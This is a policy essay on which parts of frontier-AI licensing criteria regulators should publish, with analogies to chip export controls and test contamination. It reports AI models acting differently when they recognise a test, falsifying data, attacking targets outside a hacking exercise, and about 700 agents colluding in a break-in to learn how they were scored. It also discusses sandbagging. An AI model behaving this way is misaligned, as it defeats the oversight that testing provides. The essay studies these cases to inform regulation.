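US limits on chip exports are a harder case, because the regulator has no test conditions to hide. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips that met two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed at which chips exchange data, set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

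This was legal, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its analysis of the controls. It was also gaming in the sense used here, because the government wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI and the slower connections did little to limit it. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, says that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips.

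The bureau rewrote the thresholds in October 2023, dropping the one for connection speed and adding one for performance density, which is computing performance divided by chip area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that the density threshold would stop buyers from getting round the controls with a larger number of smaller chips. A data-centre chip needed an ordinary licence if its performance score was at least 4,800, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

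Below that, the bureau created a middle zone for data-centre chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. To sell one to China, an exporter had to notify the bureau and wait 25 days for a reply. Soon afterwards, Tom's Hardware published the reported specifications of three new Nvidia chips for China in *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

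| Chip | Performance score | Performance density | The threshold it stays just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

The H20 was 1.3% below the threshold that would have required a notification. Even so, the new thresholds achieved more than the old ones. The A800 had only its connection speed reduced, whereas the H20's performance score was about 15% of the H100's, so a Chinese company would need many more chips to train the same model. The remaining gap was that the thresholds didn't count memory speed. The H20's memory speed was very high, which makes a chip good at running models that are already trained.

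Keeping the thresholds secret would have been a poor remedy. Exporters have to know whether they need a licence before they ship a chip, and under the fair notice principle a court might cancel a penalty for crossing a secret threshold. Nvidia could also have found the threshold by asking officials. If it lay between scores of 1,600 and 4,800, yes-or-no answers about five designs would have narrowed it to a band 100 points wide, because each answer halves the range. Firms can do this with any secret threshold they can ask about repeatedly, unless officials refuse to answer or change the threshold as they go.

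The middle zone was a cleverer idea. Exporters knew from the thresholds exactly when to notify the bureau, but CSET noted that nobody outside knew the standard officials would then apply. A company that designed a chip to fall just short of the licence requirement therefore still faced an uncertain review. That uncertainty had some of the effect of hidden weights, but most exporters could tell from the public numbers that they need not worry about it. Nvidia seems to have responded by designing chips that fall below the middle zone as well.

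Public thresholds also did not make the government very predictable. The 2023 rules were due to take effect on November 17, but according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), officials told Nvidia on October 23 that the rules applied immediately to its most powerful data-centre chips. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the government halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and let them resume three months later.

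In January 2026, the bureau agreed to review exports to China case by case for chips with scores below 21,000, nearly nine times the H20's. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a second condition, a ceiling on memory bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds had not covered. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The rise from 2,400 to 21,000 reflected a change in policy towards China, which Nvidia could not have foreseen by studying the old thresholds.

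Officials have since paid more attention to who gets the chips. In November 2026, the bureau extended its controls on sales to data centres that other companies run abroad, and required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that chips would be sent on from there. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sellers must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A chip designer can't get around this check by changing a specification, but a buyer can lie about its ownership. IFP says that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips. Inspections and penalties are the remedy for such fraud, which the published thresholds neither helped nor hindered.

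In the chip case, regulators lost most of their time between rewrites of the rule. Nvidia modified an existing chip to fall under the first thresholds in about a month, but those thresholds stood for a year because officials took longer to agree on new ones. A threshold for training computation has the same weakness, because officials can't vary the test without changing the rule. With a hacking test, they can publish what a model must not be able to do and still choose which networks it will face each time.

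## Can the tests for frontier models be published without spoiling them?

Officials will need to change the questions in a hacking test often, because a question can become useless once a model or its developer has seen it.

### How a test spoils

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. If somebody posts a test and its answers online, a later model may learn them in training, even if nobody intended it. Researchers call this contamination. The model's score then partly measures how much of the test it memorized.

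In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test of 500 repairs to public software projects. Every frontier model the company checked could reproduce some of the original repairs, or details of the task descriptions, from memory. A model with web access can also find answers during the test. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 found leaked answers to nine of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a test of online research. On two more questions, the model worked out which test it was taking and tracked down the answers. Eleven questions barely change the score, but a regulator would worry about the last two, because the model recognised the test by itself.

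A developer can also tune a model to a familiar format without seeing any live questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When they trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test did not improve.

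"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by two points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about four points too high, and if the developer reports only that one, readers will think the model is better than it is. A regulator can avoid this problem by testing the version that the company plans to release and counting every attempt.

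### Checking with fresh questions

Held-out questions can reveal whether a published test has spoiled. Suppose a model scores 90% on 200 published questions and 70% on 200 fresh ones of equal difficulty. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much luck would typically move it, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. The 20-point gap is about five standard errors, far too large for luck to explain. Smaller gaps take more questions to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% would be only 1.5 standard errors, and the regulator would need about 350 questions of each kind to reach two.

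The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. A regulator can arrange this by writing 400 questions at once and publishing a random half. If it has already published the first set, it can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before publication. If the older model also does 20 points worse on the fresh set, the fresh questions are harder.

Gaming a test of dangerous skills lowers the score on the published tasks. The model in the earlier example, which the company trained to decline every task in the public pool, would score zero there but might still break into a fifth of the fresh networks. A gap between the two scores doesn't prove bad faith, since accidental contamination can also produce one, but the regulator can rely on the fresh score whatever the cause.

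Developers use a version of this check themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, reports that half of the prompts in one set of jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. It also reports that OpenAI dropped two older tests because nearly all recent models' scores were close to the maximum. A regulator would therefore need new questions now and then even if none leaked.

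Freshly written questions can also show how far a single good score overstates a model's reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 new questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

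Chance alone would explain some of that fall. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, and makes its errors at random, will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The questions also came from a set on which at least one model had already failed, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. The result still matters for a regulator's pass mark, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time will eventually comply if somebody keeps asking. A regulator can publish a requirement for consistency without revealing any of the questions.

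### Models that recognise a test

Fresh questions cannot catch a model that behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, because it may recognise the fresh ones as tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests by asking 12 models to sort 746 records of models at work into those from tests (413) and those from real use (333).

Each model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

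These figures show what a model can do when asked directly, but not how often it thinks about tests unprompted or whether it then acts differently. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, on the untested assumption that the models answer honestly. The ranking could also change depending on which company's models produced the real conversations.

Other evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra before its release and found references to being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because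 the model so often recognised the test.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model recognised tests at significant rates and did not always say so in its written reasoning. For Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit records, these tools linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to discount the safety results.

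One small experiment has tried to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another post on the forum, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Anthropic had reported only modest effects on behaviour for Sonnet 5 in June, so the effect may be recent or may depend heavily on the task.

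Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it had correctly spotted a simulation, the results would exaggerate the danger. But AISI noted that other companies' models had previously mistaken real systems for simulated ones, so a model that attacks when it believes it is in a simulation may still do real damage.

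Keeping a test secret does little to stop a model from recognising it, because a model can spot a test it has never seen from its style. Volkswagen's cars similarly detected emissions tests, and European regulators responded partly by testing cars on the road. The equivalent for AI is to test models on real work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, and found that Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A regulator has no such stock of real tasks and would have to ask developers for theirs, which raises problems of privacy and trust.

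A test can become useless if models easily recognise it. In 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of staged scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model's responses had often mentioned that it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. Li and colleagues propose that testers report how recognisable each test is alongside its results, so that readers can judge how far to trust the score.

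### The agents that went looking for the scoring system

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that models may also try to find out how a test works. OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the benchmark scored them, rather than for its answers.

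Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, which the benchmark's makers had not intended. The agents had also read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scoring system would examine how they had reached each answer and reject anything irregular. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included that check.

A public description of a test's method can therefore reach the model as well as its developer, and the model may act on a wrong reading of it. Secret scoring details can also become a target for attack. Publishing the scoring code might have removed the reason for the attack, but it would also have shown the agents which answers they could get away with. A safer lesson for regulators is to give secret tests strong security against the models that take them, and to check that every task has a solution.

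METR's team read only part of the material directly and relied heavily on AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text said so.

### What American and British testers publish

According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), CAISI's evaluations include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Earlier testing of Anthropic's safeguards found weaknesses, which the company then fixed. In a case like that, the developer needs the details, but the public is better off if they aren't published until the company has fixed the weaknesses.

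CAISI has published reports on only a few of its more than 40 evaluations. In late 2024, CAISI, under its former name, and AISI published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's later public reports have mostly covered Chinese models that anyone can download. In September 2025, it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. After a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

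The DeepSeek report shows that officials can publish scores and describe their methods while keeping the private questions secret. Outsiders could rerun the public benchmarks to check those scores, which made the private results somewhat easier to believe. But an American agency has little to lose by reporting on a rival country's models. Developers who want to know how CAISI would judge their own unreleased model would learn more from reports on models like theirs.

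AISI publishes more of its tools. It released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use, and two of its researchers co-wrote *EvalDetectBench*, which works with any test built for Inspect. Some of its results on unreleased models appear in the developers' system cards. Astra's card gives AISI's counts for the hacking exercises, along with its caveats that the exercises were simulations and covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour. A reader learns roughly what the testers did and how many times, but not enough to prepare a model for the next round. The weakness of this arrangement is that the public gets the results from the company AISI was testing.

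### What a classified test protects and what it costs

The US government's classified hacking benchmark, created under the June 2026 order, goes further than either practice. Some secrecy of this kind is unavoidable. The model answer to a good question about biological weapons may contain information that the test is meant to keep from attackers, and a realistic hacking task may depend on a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Classification also keeps the questions out of training data.

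When a test is secret, outsiders can't check whether it measures what officials think it does, and even respected tests contain serious mistakes. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, it found faults in 82 of them, including checks that rejected correct solutions. The company had chosen tasks that were likely to have problems, but the 82 faulty tasks still make up 16% of the whole test. Outsiders could find the faults because they could read the tasks. ExploitGym also contained impossible tasks. If a classified hacking test had similar faults, capable models would fail the faulty tasks, and officials would think the models less dangerous than they are.

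The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that because the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard, nobody with the right technical knowledge can catch an error. A wrong decision could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without a review, and either way the developer could not identify the error.

### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

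A regulator could publish the threshold and the method but not the questions. OpenAI does this with the "Critical" level of hacking skill in its own safety policy, which Astra was the first of its models to reach. A model reaches the level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, without human help.
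- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

No developer can get below this threshold by memorising answers, because it describes an ability rather than a score. The wording leaves room for judgment about what counts as "many" systems, so a developer also needs to know roughly how testers will measure the ability, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the tools the model may use. Publishing these details carries some risk that developers will tune their models to the format, as the Chatbot Arena experiment showed, but fresh questions in a varied format would reveal much of that tuning.

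Keeping test questions secret is hard because testers often reach a model through the developer's own servers, which process every question. If each review used 50 tasks drawn at random from a secret pool of 1,000, a company that recorded them would have seen 5% of the pool after one review and about 40% after ten. Officials can forbid such records, but they would have trouble checking whether companies comply.

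The remedy is to rotate the questions and use each one only a few times. If officials discarded every task after a single use, eight reviews a year would require 400 new tasks. They would also have to keep the test about equally hard from year to year, or the same model might pass one year and fail the next. They could run an older model on both years' tests, as in the check for contamination, and adjust the pass mark for any difference.

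Officials could then release the questions they had retired. Outsiders could see what the test had looked like and check it for mistakes, and developers could see how officials turned the published threshold into tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* similarly makes about a fifth of its questions public, though these are still in use. A random sample would be better evidence of quality than a selection by officials, who might pick the best questions. Some retired questions, particularly those about biological weapons, would have to stay secret permanently. Release also comes late, because officials may already have used a question to decide about several models by the time they retire it.

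If test questions must stay secret, a second body could audit them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres that the US government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and expert staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision.

Independence from developers matters. Epoch AI built a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, and in early 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems, though Epoch had held back about 50 as a check. But the centres in the proposal work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose test they were checking. A team from AISI, or auditors who answered to Congress, would be more independent, though they would need clearance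 to see the questions.

Without revealing any task, an auditor could report what share of the tasks it had found faulty, how well scores predicted success against real systems, how often models recognised the test, and whether scores on old and new tasks had begun to diverge. Developers would still not know the tasks, but they would have some reason to trust a failing score.

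## Which parts of the criteria should be published, and how?

If Congress created a licence for frontier models, the regulator would have good reason to keep its test items secret. But the items are only one part of its criteria, and it would have to decide separately whether to publish each of the others.

### Layer by layer

A regulator can publish its aims at almost no risk, since developers can't game them. But this helps developers plan only a little, even if the regulator also explains how to weigh one aim against another. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not yet passed, assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The model meets the standard if the chance of a catastrophe is below 2.5%. One careful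 assessor might estimate 1% and another 5%, so a developer who knows the aim might still be unable to predict the ruling.

Clear factors help smaller developers most, because a company that knows which models officials review can tell whether its own will be reviewed. But a badly chosen factor can distort developers' decisions. Because the White House framework reportedly covers only closed-source models, a developer could avoid review by letting anyone download its model, and it could then no longer withdraw the model if people misused it. The regulator needs a better factor, because hiding the exemption would not help for long when any developer that asked about an open model would learn of it.

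Whether to publish the exact threshold for coverage is harder to decide. Developers could aim just under a public threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip, and foreign intelligence services could learn from it too. Honest developers lose little from secrecy if officials answer quickly when a company asks whether its model is covered. So the regulator could keep the exact threshold secret and publish a lower floor below which companies don't need to ask. The FRONTIER Act's stricter duties, for example, apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, which a start-up can check in its own accounts. A cheap but dangerous model would fall below such a floor, so officials would still need the power to review it.

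The threshold for approval should be public. Without it, a developer cannot work out how much to spend on safeguards, and a court might overturn a refusal for lack of fair notice. In the theory of secret stress tests, banks can take the pass mark into account but don't know the regulator's estimate for their own assets. That estimate is more like a model's score on tests its developer has never seen, so the theory is not an argument for hiding the threshold. European regulators likewise publish the limit for nitrogen oxide emissions but let traffic and weather vary the test drive. This evidence is indirect, because no AI regulator has yet published a threshold for approval.

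*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, would have federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, within six months. The government already publishes scales like this for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. A developer could then look up which safeguards it needed. Six months is very short, however, for a question that researchers still list as open.

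To rehearse, developers need an outline of the test methods, including roughly how many tasks to expect, which tools the model may use and whether its safety filters will be on. They don't need the exact prompts or number of attempts, and could tune their filters to both if they knew them. Firms seem to tune their products to a format they know, as with Chatbot Arena and the old European emissions test.

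Live test items should stay secret until officials retire them. The evidence for secrecy is strongest for these items, because models memorise tests that reach the internet. Developers lose little as long as they can study retired items and outside auditors check the live ones.

Regulators should publish the entire procedure, since a hostile government would learn almost nothing from it. They should also publish the rules for choosing trusted partners, who get a model early. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital or power company could then see whether it qualifies, and officials could still keep the list of partners private. Some companies would exaggerate their importance to get early access, so officials would have to check applications.

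Outsiders can best check whether regulators treat companies equally by reading the published reasons for past rulings. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, reports that the June directive against Anthropic followed a jailbreak found by another company, which alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety tests. It adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and was treated very differently. The comparison relies on a software company's web page about coding ability, so it is weak evidence of unfairness, but outsiders can't settle the question without the officials' reasons. Companies' own accounts can't replace those reasons, as the FDA found with drug companies.

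| Layer | Gain for planning and equal treatment | Gaming or security risk | Verdict | Strength of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Small | Almost none | Publish | Strong |
| Factors | Large for smaller developers | Some, if officials choose a factor badly | Publish, with definitions | Fairly strong |
| Threshold for coverage | Moderate | Developers can aim just below it; foreign governments learn from it | Publish a floor; the exact score can stay secret | Weak; the chip controls and the tax service's audit formula are only rough parallels |
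| Threshold for approval | Large | Moderate if developers have never seen the test items | Publish | Moderate; support comes from theory and car testing |
| Test methods | Moderate | Developers tune models to the format | Publish an outline and vary the details | Moderate |
| Live test items | Small | Severe | Keep secret; release samples later | Strong |
| Procedure, timetable and partner criteria | Large | Almost none | Publish in full | Strong |
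| Reasons for past rulings | Large | They can reveal a working attack | Publish with redactions, after the developer has fixed the flaw | Moderate |

### What current proposals would make public

Most American proposals of 2026 would have companies publish more about their safety work than officials would publish about their rulings. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would publish their safety frameworks, including how they set risk thresholds, and the results of a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to hire a private "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The company would publish each of the verifier's reports within 30 days and explain any redactions. But the bill does not require verifiers to publish their test plans in advance, so outsiders would learn the methods only afterwards,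 from the unredacted parts of the report.

Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, likes this division of labour because it sets one public standard while letting competing verifiers keep improving their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also favours keeping detailed technical standards out of the law so that it stays flexible. But two similar models could get different results from different verifiers. Developers would also pay their own verifiers, and Sexton warns that badly designed verifiers could become rubber stamps.

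The company would decide when to launch, and a verifier's approval would not be a licence. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a launch only on the ground of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill is much more specific about this power, requiring every order to describe the danger, any fix that would remove it and the criteria for lifting the order. By Anthropic's account, the June directive gave no specifics. Before making a formal finding, officials must apply any methods the Secretary has published for assessing such risks, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any.

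The Secretary can also issue a provisional order before making a formal finding. It lapses within 45 days, while a final order lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal. The Secretary must publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. Anthropic's suspension lasted 18 days, so under this bill the public might have seen only the decision to lift it. No court could have reviewed the order in that time, except on constitutional claims.

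The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users, could argue that the procedure did not apply.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June by the same two sponsors, would have given officials broader power to publish criteria. The Commerce Secretary could have issued regulations, after public comment, setting thresholds and methods for assessing risk, and CAISI's director would have posted them on NIST's website. This power would have expired after three years. The July bill mentions only "minimum requirements" for companies' frameworks, which may leave most thresholds to the companies.

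OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory review in which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but the developer would make the final decision. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has an interest in a reviewer that can't block its products, but its plan would still give the public more information than the present framework does. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants civilian scientists to oversee frontier safety, while the White House put the NSA in charge. A civilian agency would probably find it easier to publish its methods.

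Sexton wants new frontier models to be licensed. CAISI or licensed verifiers would have to answer "Is this model safe to release?" before each launch, and a model that failed could not go on sale. The memo objects that neither House proposal requires anyone to make this judgment. Evaluations would be "as transparent as practicable", and any decision to block a model would have a time limit, but the memo sets no consequence for a late review.

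In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked six senior officials to set out their standards within 30 days, in unclassified form with a classified annex if necessary. They asked for the criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, the timelines and the appeal process. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how they would treat developers with comparable models alike. The senators argue that customers who can't predict restrictions will turn to Chinese models, and mention a Chinese lab whose share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's suspension. That rise reflects investors' expectations, which are weaker evidence than customers switching.

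| Proposal | What would be public | Who decides on a release | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Companies' frameworks, redacted audits and verifiers' reports; final orders and decisions to lift orders | The company, unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | There is no review before release; emergency orders lapse by themselves |
| Great American AI Act draft | Companies' frameworks; any thresholds and methods that Commerce sets | The company | There is no review before release |
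| OpenAI | CAISI's findings and the company's response | The company, after a mandatory evaluation | The company may release the model |
| Sexton, for Third Way | Evaluations, as far as practicable | CAISI or licensed verifiers | No stated consequence |
| Senators' letter | Standards, criteria for restrictions, timelines and appeals | The administration, until Congress passes a law | No stated consequence |
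| Federation of American Scientists | Criteria for trusted partners | Federal agencies, after work by outside assessors | No stated consequence |

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in autumn 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

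### One model under two regimes

To see what publication would change, suppose the invented hacking review has two parts. Officials first test the model with its safety filters off, on 50 fresh tasks, and approve it if it completes ten or fewer. A model that completes more can still get a licence if skilled testers, working with the filters on, can get it to complete no more than two of another 50 tasks. Both limits are public, but no developer has seen the tasks.

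A developer finds that its model completes 24% of the practice tasks it has written. If the official tasks are equally hard, the model has a 32% chance of completing ten or fewer. The developer then spends $15 million on safeguards, including a filter for hacking requests and software that suspends suspicious accounts. It hires outside testers, who still get the model to complete 4% of the practice tasks. The chance of passing the second part is then 68%, so the overall chance of approval is

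0.32 + 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.78

The next table shows how much depends on the quality of the safeguards.

| Share of tasks that testers complete despite the safeguards | Chance of passing the second part | Overall chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 23% | 47% |
| 4% | 68% | 78% |
| 2% | 92% | 95% |

If a refusal would cost the developer $60 million, safeguards that raise its chance of approval from 32% to 78% are worth about $28 million, nearly twice what they cost. If testers could still complete 8% of the tasks, the safeguards would be worth only $9 million. The published limits would then give the developer good reason to improve the safeguards before it applied, as the regulator wants.

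They also make the test easier to game. The developer could train its model to do badly on anything that resembles a hacking exercise, and fresh tasks might not reveal this if they share a recognisable style. It could also weaken the model until it completed 15% of the tasks, at which point it would pass the first part 88% of the time without any safeguards. That would be honest compliance if the model had really lost the ability. If officials announced that testers would get 20 attempts at each task, the developer could stop improving its filter once it withstood 20, although a determined attacker might try hundreds of times. Officials could avoid this by publishing only a range for the number of attempts.

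If both limits are secret, the developer still knows that its model completes 24% of practice tasks, but it thinks the limit is equally likely to be five, ten or 25 tasks out of 50. Its chance of passing would be 1%, 32% or almost 100%, which averages 44%. It also doesn't know whether officials give any credit for safeguards, so it can't work out what its $15 million would buy. It might pay for safeguards that don't affect the ruling, or guess that the limit is generous and add none.

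Secrecy protects the test better against newcomers than against large developers. A first-time applicant has no earlier rulings to learn from, so it can't aim just below the limit. A large developer that submits several models a year learns something from each ruling, and could submit slightly different versions to find the limit.

### Making rulings predictable without revealing the tests

A review deadline lets a company plan a launch date even if it can't predict the ruling. Under OpenAI's version, the company can go ahead if the review is late, which puts pressure on officials to finish. But CAISI has a budget of only $15 million, according to Sexton, and in a busy month a model could get through without anyone having examined it. A developer could also delay the review by answering questions slowly. If a late review counted as a refusal, officials could block a model by doing nothing.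 As a compromise, officials could have one short extension, with written reasons, after which the company could release the model only to trusted partners. Even then, officials in a hurry may refuse a model because they are unsure about it.

Advance consultation would help small companies most, as long as they get the same access as large ones. The FDA, for example, meets with applicants before their trials. By contrast, Stan reported that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview of its framework. One objection is that questions use up scarce staff time and can gradually reveal a secret threshold. Officials could allow every company the same small number of formal questions per model and publish a general version of each answer. Another objection is that officials might find it awkward to refuse a model after approving its testing plan.

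Published reasons let a developer compare its case with earlier ones, though redactions can make the reasons nearly useless, as in some of the FDA's letters. A harder problem is that officials can avoid giving reasons by making a request instead of issuing a formal order, as they did with GPT-5.6. In their letter, the senators ask how officials record the changes they request informally, including when they hint at a penalty. Requiring officials to log every such request would help, although they could easily leave out a telephone call.

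Advance notice of a change in criteria protects developers that are halfway through training a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, new coverage thresholds would take effect only 180 days after publication, but this delay protects nobody because the bill lets officials raise the thresholds and never lower them. Raising a threshold releases companies from their duties, so the delay only makes them wait for relief. Officials also couldn't use this power to cover the many strong models that now take fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

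A better clause would require advance notice of stricter criteria. The objection is that companies would rush to release models before the change, and that 180 days may be as long as a generation of models lasts. Public comment adds delay, which was one of Barr's complaints about the stress-test reform. The regulator would need an exception for newly discovered attacks and would have to justify each use in writing, but officials would be tempted to invoke it often.

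### Scoring the forecasts

A regulator could measure whether its rulings were becoming more predictable, much as economists measure the predictability of the Federal Reserve's decisions. Before each ruling, it would ask developers, independent experts and professional forecasters for the probability of approval. Afterwards, it would score each forecast as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with approval counting as 1 and refusal as 0. The average over many rulings is called the Brier score, and a lower score means the forecasts were more accurate.

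A forecaster who gives an approval an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the approval comes and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.16 by answering 80% and 0.18 by answering 95%, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A developer with millions at stake might still misreport its forecast to influence officials, so the regulator should keep forecasts sealed until after the ruling.

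Outsiders can score well without understanding the criteria. A forecaster who knows only that officials approve eight models in ten, and always answers 80%, will average 0.16. The regulator should therefore compare forecasters' scores with that baseline. It should also be careful about making a low score a target for itself, because it could make its rulings perfectly predictable by approving every model.

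The main difficulty is that there would be few rulings. Suppose that publishing the criteria let well-calibrated forecasters be 90% sure of each outcome instead of 80%. Their average score would fall from 0.16 to 0.09. But the score for a single ruling typically varies by about 0.24 by chance, so the regulator would need roughly 94 rulings before publication and 94 after it for the difference to reach two standard errors. At eight reviews a year, that would take more than 23 years.

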